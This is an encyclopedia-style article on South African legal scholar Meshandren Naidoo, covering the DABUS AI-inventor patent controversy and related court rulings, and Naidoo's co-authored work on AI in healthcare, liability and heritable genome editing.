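# Meshandren Naidoo: South African legal scholar of AI and health law

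## Naidoo's studies, posts and research setting

Meshandren Naidoo is a South African legal scholar who writes on patents, artificial intelligence (AI) and health law. Naidoo came to notice in August 2021, just after South Africa's patent office granted a patent naming an AI system, DABUS, as the inventor of a food container. Many patent lawyers called the grant a mistake, but Naidoo defended it, first alone in the press and then in a journal commentary with Donrich Thaldar, a law professor at the University of KwaZulu-Natal (UKZN) in Durban. That same August, *Artificial Intelligence system as inventor in South African patent application* (2021), a post on the intellectual property blog IPKat, discussed the two scholars' reasoning alongside an Australian judgment. Mukwevho and Oriakhogba (2024) wrote in *Situating Liability for Patent Infringement by Artificial Intelligence Systems in South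 Africa* that no other country had yet granted such a patent.

### Degrees and posts

Naidoo took two law degrees at UKZN: an LLB, which South African lawyers need to practise, and an LLM, a master's. The LLM research was on patents for CRISPR, a gene-editing tool. Naidoo and Thaldar (2022) turned it into a journal article, *Clearing the CRISPR Patent Landscape*. In the acknowledgements, they credit Thaldar as supervisor of the LLM and Julian Kinderlerer as co-supervisor, and thank South Africa's National Research Foundation and a UKZN health research grant for support. They cite web pages they consulted as early as August 2019, so they were probably working together about two years before the DABUS patent.

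By August 2021 Naidoo had started a doctorate. On 5 August TechCentral, a South African technology news site, republished an article Naidoo had written for The Conversation, where academics write for general readers. The byline describes Naidoo as a PhD fellow at UKZN and a legal content researcher and editor for LexisNexis, a legal publisher. It lists both posts under the university's name and gives no starting date for either. In the article, Naidoo says the doctorate "aims to address the gaps in patent law created by AI inventorship", which means naming an AI system rather than a human as the inventor in a patent application.

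Later sources add little. The CRISPR article, published in spring 2022, lists Naidoo as a "Doctoral Fellow" with the LLB and LLM but no doctorate. An August 2023 paper gives Naidoo's affiliation as UKZN's School of Law, without a title. The World Economic Forum's undated author page, *Meshandren Naidoo*, lists the same two posts as the 2021 byline in almost the same words, so it is more likely copied from that byline than a later update.

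Searches under Naidoo's name found no record of a doctoral thesis, a later post or any publication after August 2023. The thesis's title and supervisor, the date of any award, Naidoo's current role and the years of the two earlier degrees are unknown. Little can be concluded from this, because universities sometimes hold theses back for a time and editorial work at a legal publisher seldom carries a public byline. The most likely places to find these details are UKZN's thesis repository and Naidoo's ORCID record (0000-0002-8547-0380, an identifier that researchers use to keep their publications together).

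### Publications

Naidoo's main publications fall within two years. *AI inventorship*, a commentary by Thaldar and Naidoo (2021), followed the press article and considered whether the patent office had decided correctly. The CRISPR article and a set of policy proposals on AI in healthcare appeared in 2022. The proposals' first author, Shiniel Naidoo, is a different person. The latest publication, *Mapping the regulatory landscape of AI in healthcare in Africa* by Townsend, Sihlahla and colleagues (2023), surveys African law.

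| Date | Authors or outlet | Subject | Journal | Meshandren Naidoo's place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2021 | TechCentral, from The Conversation | The DABUS patent | None (press) | Sole author |
| 29 November 2021 | Thaldar and Naidoo | AI inventorship in South African law | South African Journal of Science | Second of two |
| 2022 | Naidoo and Thaldar | CRISPR patents | South African Law Journal | First of two |
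| 2022 | Shiniel Naidoo and colleagues | Policy on AI in healthcare | South African Journal of Bioethics and Law | Third of five |
| 24 August 2023 | Townsend and colleagues | Regulation of AI in healthcare in 12 countries | Frontiers in Pharmacology | Third of six |

Thaldar co-wrote every journal paper in the table, so Naidoo's own positions are hard to separate from those shared with co-authors. Only the press article presents Naidoo's views alone.

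The surname Naidoo can also cause confusion. A citation to "Naidoo et al. 2022" on healthcare policy refers to Shiniel Naidoo, whom DS-I Africa, a research consortium on health data, listed in 2023 as a master's student at UKZN with a dissertation on the transparency of automated decisions in healthcare. Both Naidoos co-wrote the 2022 paper and the 2023 survey. Thaldar interviewed them in separate episodes of the podcast *DiscoverHealth Law*, Shiniel Naidoo on healthcare policy and Meshandren Naidoo on whether the DABUS patent makes an AI system a legal person. A third scholar, Theshaya Naidoo, is a doctoral candidate in law at the same university. According to *Theshaya Naidoo*, a 2025 scholarship profile by Canon Collins, the doctorate is on neurotechnology and the South African courts.

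### Thaldar's group and the DS-I Africa Law project

In 2022, DS-I Africa described Thaldar as a former advocate at the Pretoria Bar who had worked on human rights cases, still ran a private practice in fertility law, and chaired UKZN's Health Law & Ethics Research Interest Group. He was an associate professor when the CRISPR article appeared and a full professor by November 2024, when DS-I Africa credited him with more than 70 journal articles and 18 reported cases as counsel.

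The group's podcast covers surrogacy, egg and sperm donors, the ownership of human tissue and genetic data, South Africa's data protection statute, and heritable human genome editing, in which the genes of an embryo, egg or sperm are changed in a way that passes to later generations. Thaldar (2025) was still defending the group's work on genome editing against a published critique. In much of this work, the group favours leaving science free. In one episode, Thaldar and Michaela Steytler, a co-author, argue that freedom should be the default in science policy and that the state should regulate only where it can justify doing so under the Constitution. The commentary on AI inventorship ends by praising South Africa's step as "progressive and pro-science". Naidoo's defence of the patent was therefore consistent with the group's general view, whatever Naidoo may have concluded in the doctorate.

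Funding for work on AI came in two stages. The Human Sciences Research Council (HSRC, 2020), a state research agency, announced that Thaldar and his group were among eight recipients who would share $200,000 from Facebook for research on AI, ethics and human rights in Africa. Thaldar's project was on AI in South African healthcare, and he promised practical recommendations. The 2022 healthcare policy paper covered the same subject.

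The second grant was much larger. motoring.co.za's *UKZN School of Law awarded R18 million in research funding* (2021) reported in October that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had given the school R18 million for a project led by Thaldar on the law of data science in African health research. The project is called DS-I Africa Law, after Data Science for Health Discovery and Innovation in Africa. Scientists who want to pool health data across borders face different rules in each country, and Thaldar said the project aimed to give them legal clarity and help policymakers fit the law to the needs of people in Africa.

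The University of KwaZulu-Natal's *The legal dimensions of using data science for health discovery and innovation*, a recruitment notice, divided three years of work into five themes:

- informed consent to the use of data
- individual and community rights in genomic data
- the use of people's location data to monitor public health
- the sharing of data across borders
- the use of data as a basis for AI

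Across all five, the researchers were to examine the law of 12 countries in the light of African legal philosophy and to recommend reforms.

Meshandren Naidoo's link to the project is the 2023 survey, which covers 12 countries that Townsend and colleagues say belong to the project. According to Shiniel Naidoo's consortium profile, the survey was part of the project's fifth aim. No source lists Meshandren Naidoo as holding a post in the project. The project recruited doctoral fellows on scholarships of R180,000 to R270,000 a year, with applications closing on 15 October 2021. Naidoo was already a PhD fellow in early August, so the title probably did not come from this scheme. Naidoo may have joined the project later, but co-authorship of the survey does not establish that.

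### The legal ideas behind the work

A patent is a right, granted by the state, to stop others from making, using or selling an invention for a limited time. In return, the applicant publishes how the invention works. A patent applies only in the country or countries it is granted for, so someone who wants wide protection files in many places. Patent offices may disagree about the same invention, as they did over DABUS.

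A patent application lists an inventor and an owner, who are often different. If a chemist at a drug company devises a new compound, the chemist is listed as the inventor but the company owns the patent, usually because the employment contract transfers the rights, which lawyers call an assignment. The DABUS application lists DABUS as the sole inventor and Stephen Thaler, the American who built the system, as the owner. Software cannot sign a contract, so anyone who defends the patent has to explain how Thaler acquired the rights.

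Patent offices check applications in two ways. In a formal examination, which Naidoo calls a "checkbox sort of evaluation", an official confirms that the applicant has completed and submitted all the right forms. In a substantive examination, an examiner searches earlier patents and publications to decide whether the invention is new and whether it would have been obvious to someone skilled in the field. South Africa carried out only a formal examination before granting the DABUS patent. Naidoo and Thaldar use CRISPR to show what can happen without substantive examination. South Africa granted patents with overlapping claims to two American research institutions, the Broad Institute and the University of California, which spent years in litigation over who had first invented the key uses of CRISPR. Naidoo and Thaldar want the country to introduce substantive examination, with CRISPR applications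 among the first to be examined this way.

Critics of the DABUS patent make the same complaint about the system, and add that a proper examination would have stopped the grant. Naidoo disagrees with that addition, and one can consistently want stricter examination while thinking that DABUS should pass it. The American and European offices rejected the DABUS applications at the formal stage, before assessing the food container. A formal check can therefore identify an unusual inventor if the office treats the inventor's identity as part of the paperwork.

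Whether a machine can be an inventor depends partly on how one reads a statute. South Africa's Patents Act of 1978 refers to the inventor as "him", and the Interpretation Act of 1957 extends masculine words to women. Neither provision obviously covers machines, and a literal reader would look no further. Purposive interpretation means reading a statute in light of its purpose rather than by its literal words alone. Thaldar and Naidoo take it to be the established method in South Africa, citing the 2004 Constitutional Court judgment *Bato Star Fishing*. The method's obvious weakness is that a reader must first decide what the purpose is, and the Patents Act states little more than that it provides for the granting of patents. Any fuller purpose has to come from outside the Act, and much of the result then depends on which purpose the reader chooses.

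Legal personhood is the status of being able to hold rights and duties in law. Human beings have it, and so do companies, which act through their directors. Everything else is a legal object, which persons can own but which cannot itself own anything. Thaldar and Naidoo use the example of a dachshund. The dog cannot inherit its owner's estate, but the law forbids cruelty to it, and the owner can set up a trust to pay for its care. The law can thus give an object special treatment without making it a person. Thaldar and Naidoo classify AI systems as legal objects too.

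An object cannot be sued, so when an AI tool injures a patient, some person or company has to answer for it. Under fault-based liability, the patient must prove that somebody was negligent. A doctor is negligent if they fall short of what a reasonable practitioner in the same branch of medicine would have done. Townsend and colleagues doubt that patients could often prove this, because a doctor can hardly foresee an error inside an opaque algorithm that its own developers may have missed. Strict liability requires no proof of negligence. Under consumer laws that impose it, a patient can claim from any business in the product's supply chain, even one that took every reasonable care, but must still show that the product was unsafe or defective and caused the injury.

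## The 2021 patent naming an AI as inventor, and Naidoo's defence of it

### The applications and the grant

Stephen Thaler filed the first DABUS applications in Britain in autumn 2018, one for a food or drink container and one for an emergency light beacon. According to the UK Supreme Court's *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2023), he told the British patent office that DABUS was the inventor and that he had a right to the patents because he owned the machine. He filed the same two applications at the European Patent Office (EPO). In September 2019 he added an international application under the Patent Cooperation Treaty, which lets an applicant file once and pursue the application in many countries. Ryan Abbott, a law professor at the University of Surrey, led the legal team.

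The EPO refused Thaler's applications in January 2020. He had first claimed the European rights as DABUS's employer, then as its successor in title. Christopher Mhangwane and David Cochrane of the South African law firm Spoor & Fisher explain that the EPO held that an inventor must be a natural person (a human being), and that a machine without legal personhood cannot be an employee or transfer a right to anyone. According to Foley & Lardner (2022), the US Patent and Trademark Office at first treated the inventor's name as missing. When Thaler petitioned against this, the office replied that the wording of the US Patent Act pointed to a human inventor. It also regarded invention as a mental act and thought machines incapable of it.

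South Africa's patent office accepted the application on 24 June 2021 (IPWatchdog, *DABUS Gets Its First Patent in South Africa Under Formalities Examination*, 2021) and published the grant on 28 July without giving reasons. The entry for the inventor reads "DABUS, The invention was autonomously generated by an artificial intelligence".

*South African Patent Office’s Recent Grant of a Patent for an Invention* (2021), by the South African patent attorneys Adams & Adams, gives the fullest explanation. When an application is filed through the treaty, the treaty's rules override the Patents Act where the two conflict. Under those rules, because Thaler's international application declared who the inventor was, the office could ask for evidence of the inventor's identity only if it reasonably doubted the declaration. An applicant who is not the inventor must normally also prove how they acquired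 the right to apply. However, under a directive of April 2009, the office does not ask for that proof if the same applicant filed both the international application and the earlier application it was based on, as Thaler had.

Adams & Adams conclude that the office had almost no room to question an AI inventor and did not do so. Abbott similarly told IPWatchdog that South Africa had issued the patent "as required", based on the inventor named in the international application.

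### Naidoo's article in The Conversation

Naidoo's article, which TechCentral republished a week after the grant, offers no inside knowledge of the decision. Naidoo accepts that the office may have made a mistake. The defence is that the grant fits what the government had wanted for several years, and Naidoo cites four documents in support:

- the intellectual property policy of 2018, which began a reform of patent law
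- a white paper on science, technology and innovation from 2019
- the work of a presidential commission on the "fourth industrial revolution", a common name for the spread of AI and related technologies
- a draft national policy on data and cloud computing from 2021

Naidoo reads all four as expressing the same worry, that South Africa innovates too little, lacks funding and infrastructure, and needs technology to help solve its social and economic problems. Given that outlook and the potential of AI, Naidoo thinks granting the patent "makes sense" and might turn out to be a "strategic masterclass".

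This is a fairly weak explanation of the grant. Naidoo quotes nothing from the four documents about who can be an inventor, and a government can want more innovation without wanting machines named on patents. If Adams & Adams are right, the office never made a choice that policy could have influenced. Naidoo also overstates the foreign support by writing that Australia "followed suit", when a court there had only sent Thaler's application back to the Australian patent office for reconsideration.

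Naidoo has a better case against the critics who blamed the lack of substantive examination. Abbott, giving the applicant's side, told IPWatchdog that the applications had already passed it in Britain and at the EPO. Mupangavanhu (2025) writes in *Generative AI and South Africa’s intellectual property law* that the British and Australian offices would have considered the invention's merits only later. On either account, Thaler's applications abroad did not fail on the merits of the food container.

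The article also describes an earlier Thaler machine, which he credited with designing a cross-bristle toothbrush. Thaler patented the toothbrush with himself as the inventor. Naidoo takes this as proof that AI can produce patentable inventions. It equally suggests that the owner of such a machine can get a patent without naming the machine, a possibility several courts later raised.

### The Australian judgment and its reversal

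On 30 July 2021, two days after the South African grant, Justice Beach of the Federal Court of Australia ruled that an AI system can be an inventor. He compared "inventor" to "dishwasher", a word for whoever or whatever does the job. He thought excluding machines would leave some good inventions with no inventor and therefore no patent, defeating the Australian Patents Act's stated object of promoting technological innovation. He also reasoned that Thaler owned what DABUS produced, much as a farmer owns the offspring of the farm's animals. In their November 2021 commentary, Thaldar and Naidoo adopted much of this reasoning and wrote that the judgment had "vindicated" the South African decision.

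Five judges of the Federal Court of Australia reversed Beach's ruling on 13 April 2022 in *Commissioner of Patents v Thaler* (2022). They traced patent law back to the English Statute of Monopolies of 1624 and found that it had always been based on the idea that an invention comes from a human mind. Under the Australian Act, a patent can go only to the inventor or to someone whose claim derives from the inventor, and something with no legal identity cannot assign a right. The judges added that Beach's view of ownership had settled nothing, because Thaler's entitlement to a patent had not been at issue before him. Australia's High Court refused to hear an appeal in November 2022.

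Thaldar and Naidoo could not have foreseen this, but it removed the only judgment that supported them. Australian rulings do not bind South African courts, so their argument now has to rest on South African law.

### The argument from South African law

Thaldar and Naidoo read the word "him" in the Patents Act purposively, and take the purpose from the 2018 intellectual property policy. That policy lists innovation, technology transfer, research, industrial development and economic growth among the aims of intellectual property. Although it is forty years younger than the Act, they consider it a suitable guide because these aims are not specific to any period. They argue that AI systems may now be able to invent by themselves and that patents on those inventions would serve these aims, so "inventor" should include AI systems.

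Mhangwane and Cochrane think the wording of the Patents Act rules out an AI inventor. Section 27(1) allows a patent application by the inventor or by "any person acquiring from him the right to apply". That phrase alone is weak evidence, because "person" there means the applicant. But another provision they quote sets out what "any person other than the inventor" must file, which implies that the inventor is a person. Mupangavanhu also reads the Act as limited to human inventors, but notes that Parliament passed it long before generative AI existed.

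The Australian appeal judges objected more broadly to this kind of reasoning, warning that a court should not pick a policy it finds desirable, attribute it to a statute and then call it the statute's purpose. They thought Beach had done that, even though the Australian Act contains a clause about promoting innovation. The objection applies more strongly to Thaldar and Naidoo, because they have to take the statute's purpose from a later government policy. They also report that South African policymakers intend to reform patent law, which suggests that Parliament should make the change.

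The Federal Court of Australia also did not accept that inventions made by AI would go unpatented if the law recognised only human inventors. Both sides had agreed that Thaler was not the inventor, so the court heard no argument on whether a human might legally qualify, perhaps through their role in building and running the machine. If a human can qualify, South Africa can pursue every aim in the 2018 policy without AI inventorship. This objection is stronger than the previous one because it holds even if one accepts Thaldar and Naidoo's method and choice of purpose.

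In 2021 there was little evidence for their premise that AI can invent unaided. They cited only the DABUS application, and the UK Supreme Court later noted that nobody had investigated whether DABUS really created the inventions. The court also acknowledged that rapid advances in AI may have made the policy questions more important since Thaler applied. Better evidence that AI can invent would make those questions more pressing, but it could not settle the meaning of a word in a 1978 statute.

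#### The dead inventor

The EPO had objected that inventorship carries rights, which a machine cannot hold. Thaldar and Naidoo answer with the example of an inventor who dies before anyone files a patent application. The application must still name the dead person as inventor, although the dead hold no rights. The right to apply passes to whoever represents the estate. So an inventor need not be a legal person at the time of the application, and ownership can pass by operation of law without any act by the inventor.

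The example proves no more than that. The dead inventor was a person when they made the invention, and the estate takes over a right that already existed, whereas DABUS never had a right to pass on. The Australian appeal judges drew the opposite conclusion from similar rules in an older Australian Act. They took its provision for a deceased inventor's legal representative as one of several signs that the inventor had to be a person.

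#### The fruits of a machine

Thaldar and Naidoo then have to explain how the invention passes from DABUS to Thaler. They rely on the rule that the owner of a thing owns its fruits, as the owner of a tree owns its apples. They write that the rule applies in South Africa and that the food container is a fruit of DABUS.

The UK Supreme Court rejected this argument on 20 December 2023. Lord Kitchin, with whom the other four judges agreed, said the rule (called accession in English law) covers new physical property that comes from existing physical property. The owner of a cow, for example, owns its calf. An invention is a concept for a device or method, and he found "no principled basis" for applying the rule to it. Mhangwane and Cochrane had already raised this objection to the South African patent, borrowing it from the English Court of Appeal. A South African court could still decide otherwise,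 especially because the British statute has its own closed list of who may receive a patent. But Thaldar and Naidoo cite no South African case that treats an invention as the fruit of a machine.

The comparison with fruit has another difficulty, which Australia's Deputy Commissioner of Patents spotted when he first refused Thaler's application. A tree's owner owns its apples from the start and does not acquire them from anybody else. By the same logic, Thaler would own the invention without having acquired anything from DABUS. But section 27(1) of the South African Act requires an applicant who is not the inventor to have acquired the right to apply from the inventor.

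#### Title without an assignment

Thaldar and Naidoo reply that the Act requires proof of "title or authority", which need not be an assignment. They are right, because the patent regulations accept "an assignment or other proof" that satisfies the registrar of patents. But Thaldar and Naidoo also treat the South African and Australian statutes as alike on this point, which the firm Adams & Adams disputes. In Australia it is enough to have "derived" title from the inventor, which is broader than the South African wording about acquiring the right to apply. The firm leaves open how generously a South African court would read the narrower wording.

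Thaler also seems to have filed no proof that he was entitled to apply. Mhangwane and Cochrane found that the South African form on which applicants declare that they acquired the right by assignment no longer contained that sentence. The international application contained a declaration identifying DABUS as inventor but none about Thaler's entitlement to apply. They argue that the 2009 directive does not excuse the missing proof, because the registrar can choose what proof to accept but has no power to drop the requirement altogether.

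Adams & Adams, by contrast, think the directive spared Thaler from proving his title. If Mhangwane and Cochrane are right, the office should have refused the application even if an AI system can be an inventor. Thaldar and Naidoo do not discuss the forms in their paper, so they leave this objection unanswered.

#### An inventor that is not a person

Thaldar and Naidoo also deny that the patent makes AI a legal person. They describe an AI inventor as "a special species of legal object that has the ability to invent". Besides the dachshund, they cite historic buildings as objects that the law treats specially.

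They do not rule out legal personhood for AI in future, and separate the moral reason for it from the economic one. Morally, they write, a self-conscious AI would deserve at least the status of the higher animals, but to count as a person it would probably also need the full range of human emotions and the ability to form relationships. Economically, it could be convenient for the law to give an AI system its own rights and duties, with a human board managing its affairs as directors manage a company's. Recognising an AI as an inventor does not entail either kind of personhood.

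That is a sound reply to anyone who fears that South Africa has made software a person, but the critics have a different objection. Adams & Adams argue that the right to seek a patent belongs first to the inventor, so the inventor must be something that can hold rights. On that view, DABUS is disqualified because it is a legal object. The dachshund comparison does not answer this objection. The law protects the dog by placing duties on people, and nobody has to acquire a right from the dog, whereas Thaler could seek a patent only by acquiring that right from the inventor.

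### AI inventorship in 2025 and 2026

No other country has followed South Africa. Thaler lost in the US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit in 2022, and the US Supreme Court declined to review the case in April 2023, according to Managing IP's *SCOTUS rejects plea to review DABUS decision*. Mhangwane and Cochrane also listed rejections in New Zealand, Taiwan, India, South Korea and Israel. Mishcon de Reya's *The inventor identity crisis* (2025) still treated South Africa as the only exception.

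| Office or country | Latest known result for DABUS as inventor | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | Patent office granted the patent | July 2021 | Adams & Adams |
| EPO | Board of Appeal dismissed Thaler's appeal | December 2021 | Spoor & Fisher |
| Australia | High Court refused a further appeal | November 2022 | Spoor & Fisher |
| United States | Supreme Court declined to hear the case | April 2023 | Managing IP |
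| United Kingdom | Supreme Court dismissed Thaler's appeal | December 2023 | UK Supreme Court |
| Germany | Federal Court of Justice required a human inventor's name | June 2024 | Mupangavanhu |

These rulings leave AI-generated inventions some protection if a human is willing to be named as the inventor. Mupangavanhu reads the German decision as allowing an applicant to obtain a patent by naming at least one natural person, even if an AI system made the main contribution. The EPO's Board of Appeal knew of no case law that would stop a machine's owner or user from naming himself as the inventor. In Britain, Lord Kitchin wrote that the outcome might well have been different if Thaler had claimed to be the inventor and described DABUS as a sophisticated tool.

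Thaler eventually tried this in Britain, but in September 2025 the High Court in London held that he could not now claim to have invented things he had previously attributed to DABUS (IPKat, *No take-backs for Thaler on AI inventorship claim*, 2025). The position in the United States had not changed by March 2026, when Holland & Knight (2026) noted that the Supreme Court had also declined to hear Thaler's separate case seeking copyright for a machine's work. The firm described the patent rulings as following the same pattern.

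The patent's South African critics disagree with Thaldar and Naidoo mostly over whether the present Act already allows an AI to be an inventor. Writing in TechCentral in December 2022, Mhangwane and Cochrane did not reject the idea of an AI inventor, but said that the law would have to change first. Mupangavanhu also calls for reform so that patent law accommodates AI-generated inventions.

No South African court appears to have considered that question. In *DABUS gains territory in South Africa and Australia*, Oriakhogba (2021) asked whether the grant could survive judicial scrutiny without a change in the law. In a passage that Mupangavanhu quotes, Oriakhogba explains that the patent office usually ignores whether the inventor and applicant qualify under section 27(1). Those questions come up only if somebody applies to have the patent revoked.

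Searches found no such application and no report that the patent has lapsed. Finch's 2026 University of Cape Town dissertation, *How should South Africa legislatively provide for Artificial Intelligence*, still uses the grant as a central case study. The patent is therefore probably still in force, but only the official register can confirm that Thaler has kept paying the renewal fees.

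## Health law research with Thaldar and colleagues, 2021 to 2023

Naidoo's remaining papers are on health law, and each has a different first author. Shiniel Naidoo led a paper of policy proposals on medical AI, Thaldar led a public engagement study on heritable human genome editing, and Beverley Townsend of York Law School led the survey of 12 African countries. The genome editing study is not about AI, but gene editing was also the background to Meshandren Naidoo's master's research on CRISPR patents.

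### Policy for AI in South African healthcare

Meshandren Naidoo spoke at an online workshop on AI in South African healthcare that UKZN held in 2021. Shiniel Naidoo and four colleagues, with Meshandren Naidoo as third author, cite a recording of it in *Artificial intelligence in healthcare* (2022). They argue that South Africa's existing policies do too little to encourage medical AI, and that the country needs a national policy framework to deal with outdated legislation, bias in data and algorithms, the effect on health workers, liability for harm, and weak local innovation.

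The main statute on medical devices is the Medicines and Related Substances Act of 1965. It defines devices to include software, so it can cover a program that reads X-rays. AI systems are harder to regulate than most devices, which stay the same once they are on sale, because developers can retrain them after hospitals have started using them. Shiniel Naidoo and colleagues cite a 2019 proposal by the US Food and Drug Administration for handling such changes. Townsend and colleagues later found that, of the 12 countries they studied, only South Africa, Kenya and Uganda counted software as a medical device. Even in those three countries, the rules did not adequately provide for ranking AI systems by risk, supervising them over their whole life or checking their training data.

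The South African Health Products Regulatory Authority (SAHPRA) has since begun to fill that gap. Its *Regulatory Requirements of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), published that August, applies to importers, manufacturers and developers. But allAfrica's *Medical Devices Aren't Regulated in SA, but That Is Set to Change* reported in October 2025 that South Africa still did not register medical devices, although the law giving SAHPRA power over all of them took effect in 2017.

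Bias arises when training data leave out some of the patients a system will serve, or reflect past discrimination against them. Bottomley and Thaldar, two of the five authors, later warned that software developed outside Africa may work badly in hospitals with few resources. In *Legal and ethical principles governing the use of artificial intelligence in radiology*, Sihlahla, Donnelly and colleagues (2023) point out that bias is also a constitutional matter in South Africa, because section 9 of the Constitution prohibits unfair discrimination. They want regulators to monitor AI in clinics through error reports and audits, and they want developers and hospitals to be able to trace a wrong output to its source, which they admit is hard.

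South Africa has only 0.31 doctors per 1,000 people, according to Wenger's *South Africa charts an ethical path for AI in public services* (2025). With so few doctors, AI seems more likely to ease their workload than to replace them. Doctors who rely on it still need to know what they are responsible for. The Health Professions Council of South Africa has addressed this in Booklet 20, its first ethical guidance on AI, though it did not circulate a second version for comment. In *Clinicians and artificial intelligence*, Szabo, Kotzé and Galvin call the guidance a draft and add that clinicians remain responsible for using an AI device safely even if it is licensed.

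On innovation, Shiniel Naidoo and colleagues cite the 2019 white paper on science that Meshandren Naidoo had already used to defend the DABUS patent. Their co-author Dusty-Lee Donnelly finds in *First Do No Harm* (2022) that the national digital health strategy gives medical AI a "clear green light", but that the strategy and existing law offer developers few principles. In *Use of artificial intelligence in healthcare in South Africa* (2025), Chipps, Sibindi and colleagues reviewed only 35 articles published since 2020, with a focus on conventional machine learning and on HIV and tuberculosis.

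The government published a national AI policy framework in August 2024 as a first step towards a full policy. It covers the whole economy, whereas Shiniel Naidoo and colleagues wanted one that dealt directly with the five problems they described in healthcare. The Western Cape, where Wenger is health minister, announced its own AI policy in September 2025.

#### Reconciliation instead of litigation

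The paper's proposal on liability is the most radical of the five because it would take disputes over medical AI out of the courts. Bottomley and Thaldar (2023) explain the reasoning in *Liability for harm caused by AI in healthcare*. In their view, lawsuits put everyone involved on the defensive because they focus on who acted and whether the act was wrongful. While the technology is new, they think learning to use it well matters more.

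They therefore want a special institution for harm caused by AI in healthcare. It would have wide powers to obtain information, settle disputes through reconciliation and award patients money. It would also use what it learned to write guidelines for developers and health professionals. Bottomley and Thaldar suggest two South African models: the Commission for Conciliation, Mediation and Arbitration, which handles labour disputes, and the Road Accident Fund, which compensates people injured on public roads. The 2022 paper also cites the statute behind the Truth and Reconciliation Commission. Once the guidelines had become custom or legislation, the institution would have served its purpose and the country could consider returning to ordinary liability.

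None of this requires treating an AI system as a person. Bottomley and Thaldar say that suing the AI itself would be impractical because it owns nothing a patient could claim.

The argument about learning is a good one, since an institution that saw every serious error could spot patterns that separate courts would miss. But the threat of being sued also encourages care. Bottomley and Thaldar report this objection to no-fault compensation schemes, and it applies equally to the institution they prefer. They also leave open who would pay for the awards. Section 34 of the Constitution also entitles people to have legal disputes decided by a court or, where appropriate, another independent and impartial tribunal. An institution that investigated a case, mediated it and then ruled on it might struggle to show that it was impartial. Bottomley and Thaldar say that reconciliation has received much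 less scholarly attention than liability and needs more.

### Public views on heritable genome editing

In *A deliberative public engagement study on heritable human genome editing*, Thaldar, Shozi and colleagues (2022) set out to learn what well-informed South Africans thought of the technology. They describe the study as the first of its kind in Africa. They thought the country's law left a path open for research but was unclear on clinical use, while its leading ethics guidelines prohibited both. Meshandren Naidoo is seventh of the ten authors.

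In a deliberative study, participants learn about a subject and then discuss it with one another, whereas respondents to an ordinary poll may never have considered it. The researchers advertised on Facebook, and 2,474 people registered, of whom 1,205 were eligible. These candidates received reading material and could take an online exam on it, which required a perfect score to pass. Some took it more than 100 times. The researchers kept the 70 who had passed within ten attempts and chose 30 of them, giving extra weight to smaller groups by race, gender, education, age and religion. One withdrew, leaving 29.

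The participants met on Zoom for three evenings. Each evening they discussed one theme in small groups and then together, with neutral facilitators and a geneticist to answer questions. They voted a week before the discussions, at the end of each evening, and a week after the discussions. Each of the 13 proposals was about whether the law should let parents edit a child's genes before birth for a given purpose, assuming the editing was safe and effective. Participants could answer "always", "subject to certain conditions" or "never".

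| Purpose of the editing | "Always", a week before | "Always", a week after | p-value of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent a serious heritable disease | 65% | 93% | 0.033 |
| Prevent Down's syndrome | 45% | 79% | 0.018 |
| Prevent deafness or blindness | 66% | 79% | 0.405 |
| Prevent a less serious disease, such as asthma | 24% | 38% | 0.18 |
| Prevent albinism | 21% | 28% | 0.405 |
| Immunity to TB | 38% | 59% | 0.019 |
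| Immunity to HIV/Aids | 41% | 59% | 0.127 |
| Immunity to flu or colds | 14% | 24% | 0.782 |

The p-value is the probability of a shift at least that large if the discussions had made no difference. Only three of the shifts are significant at the usual threshold of 0.05.

Most participants would allow editing to prevent asthma and similar diseases only if the health system put more serious conditions first, and editing to prevent albinism only if it came with public education against stigma. Opposition to editing for immunity to Covid-19 rose from 24% to 41%, and 52% ended up opposing editing for immunity to flu or colds. Clear majorities rejected editing for talent, personality, sexual orientation or appearance, and the discussions did not significantly change that.

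The seriousness of the disease mattered most to participants. Many also mentioned what TB and HIV cost the public health system, which may explain why they accepted editing for immunity that people in some other countries have called immoral. Participants argued against enhancement on the grounds that parents might follow fashion and make people more alike, or choose traits that should be left to the child. Some thought higher intelligence might be an exception because all of society would benefit. Others feared it could lead to a new kind of human who would struggle to identify with everyone else.

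Thaldar and colleagues conclude that "well informed, considered public opinion in South Africa" supports editing against serious disease. A study of 29 people is too small to show that, and the researchers say they did not seek a representative sample. Fourteen participants were under 30, and eight were atheists, agnostics or humanists, in a country where most people are Christian. The exam also favoured people with time and an interest in the subject. The study is better evidence of which reasons South Africans find persuasive than of how many would vote each way.

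The votes also do not fully support the authors' policy recommendations, which are to urgently revise the guidelines that prohibited research and to adopt rules that open a path to clinical trials. Participants had to assume the technique was safe, so policymakers cannot use their answers to decide how much risk to accept in trials meant to test its safety. Four of the authors had also helped to write the five principles for regulating genome editing that the study then "affirmed". The team did publish the voting data and a transcript of the group discussions, so critics can check its interpretation.

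The dispute has since moved to a new version of the research ethics guidelines, which South Africa's health department issued in 2024. Critics read its section on heritable genome editing as permitting research that could lead to the birth of edited children. Part of the dispute is about section 57 of the National Health Act, which restricts the manipulation of genetic material in a provision on reproductive cloning. Lawyers disagree about whether it covers editing unrelated to cloning.

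### The law in 12 African countries

After earlier work on what South Africa should do, Townsend and colleagues examined what African law already provided. Naidoo is the third of six authors. The paper credits all six with a "substantial, direct, and intellectual contribution" but does not specify what each did.

The team chose twelve English-speaking countries that had hosted projects of H3Africa, a consortium for research on genetics and health. These were Botswana, Malawi, South Africa and Zimbabwe in southern Africa; Kenya, Rwanda, Tanzania and Uganda in East Africa; and Cameroon, The Gambia, Ghana and Nigeria in West and Central Africa. The team warns that these countries do not represent Africa as a whole.

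They tested their search in South Africa and Kenya, then extended it to the other ten countries, using government websites and legal databases. They kept statutes in force, official regulations, bills, government policies, ethics codes from health regulators and international instruments. They left out private-sector documents and anything not publicly available online. After they removed duplicates and superseded texts, 118 documents remained. Lawyers in eight of the countries, including South Africa and Cameroon, helped check the resulting tables. They define regulation as rules that a court can enforce, so some of the 118 documents, such as bills and government strategies, do not meet their definition.

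None of the 12 countries had a law written specifically for AI or an authority to regulate it. The authors still conclude that medical AI is regulated, because general laws on health, data, consumers and intellectual property apply to it. They ask African countries to give guidance on who, if anyone, owns what generative AI produces.

#### Health data

Developers need large amounts of accurate patient data to train and test medical AI. Townsend and colleagues see two dangers to privacy: someone may collect or share the data unlawfully, and patients may be unable to see or control what others do with it. Nine of the 12 countries had specific data protection laws, while Cameroon, The Gambia and Malawi had only scattered provisions in other laws.

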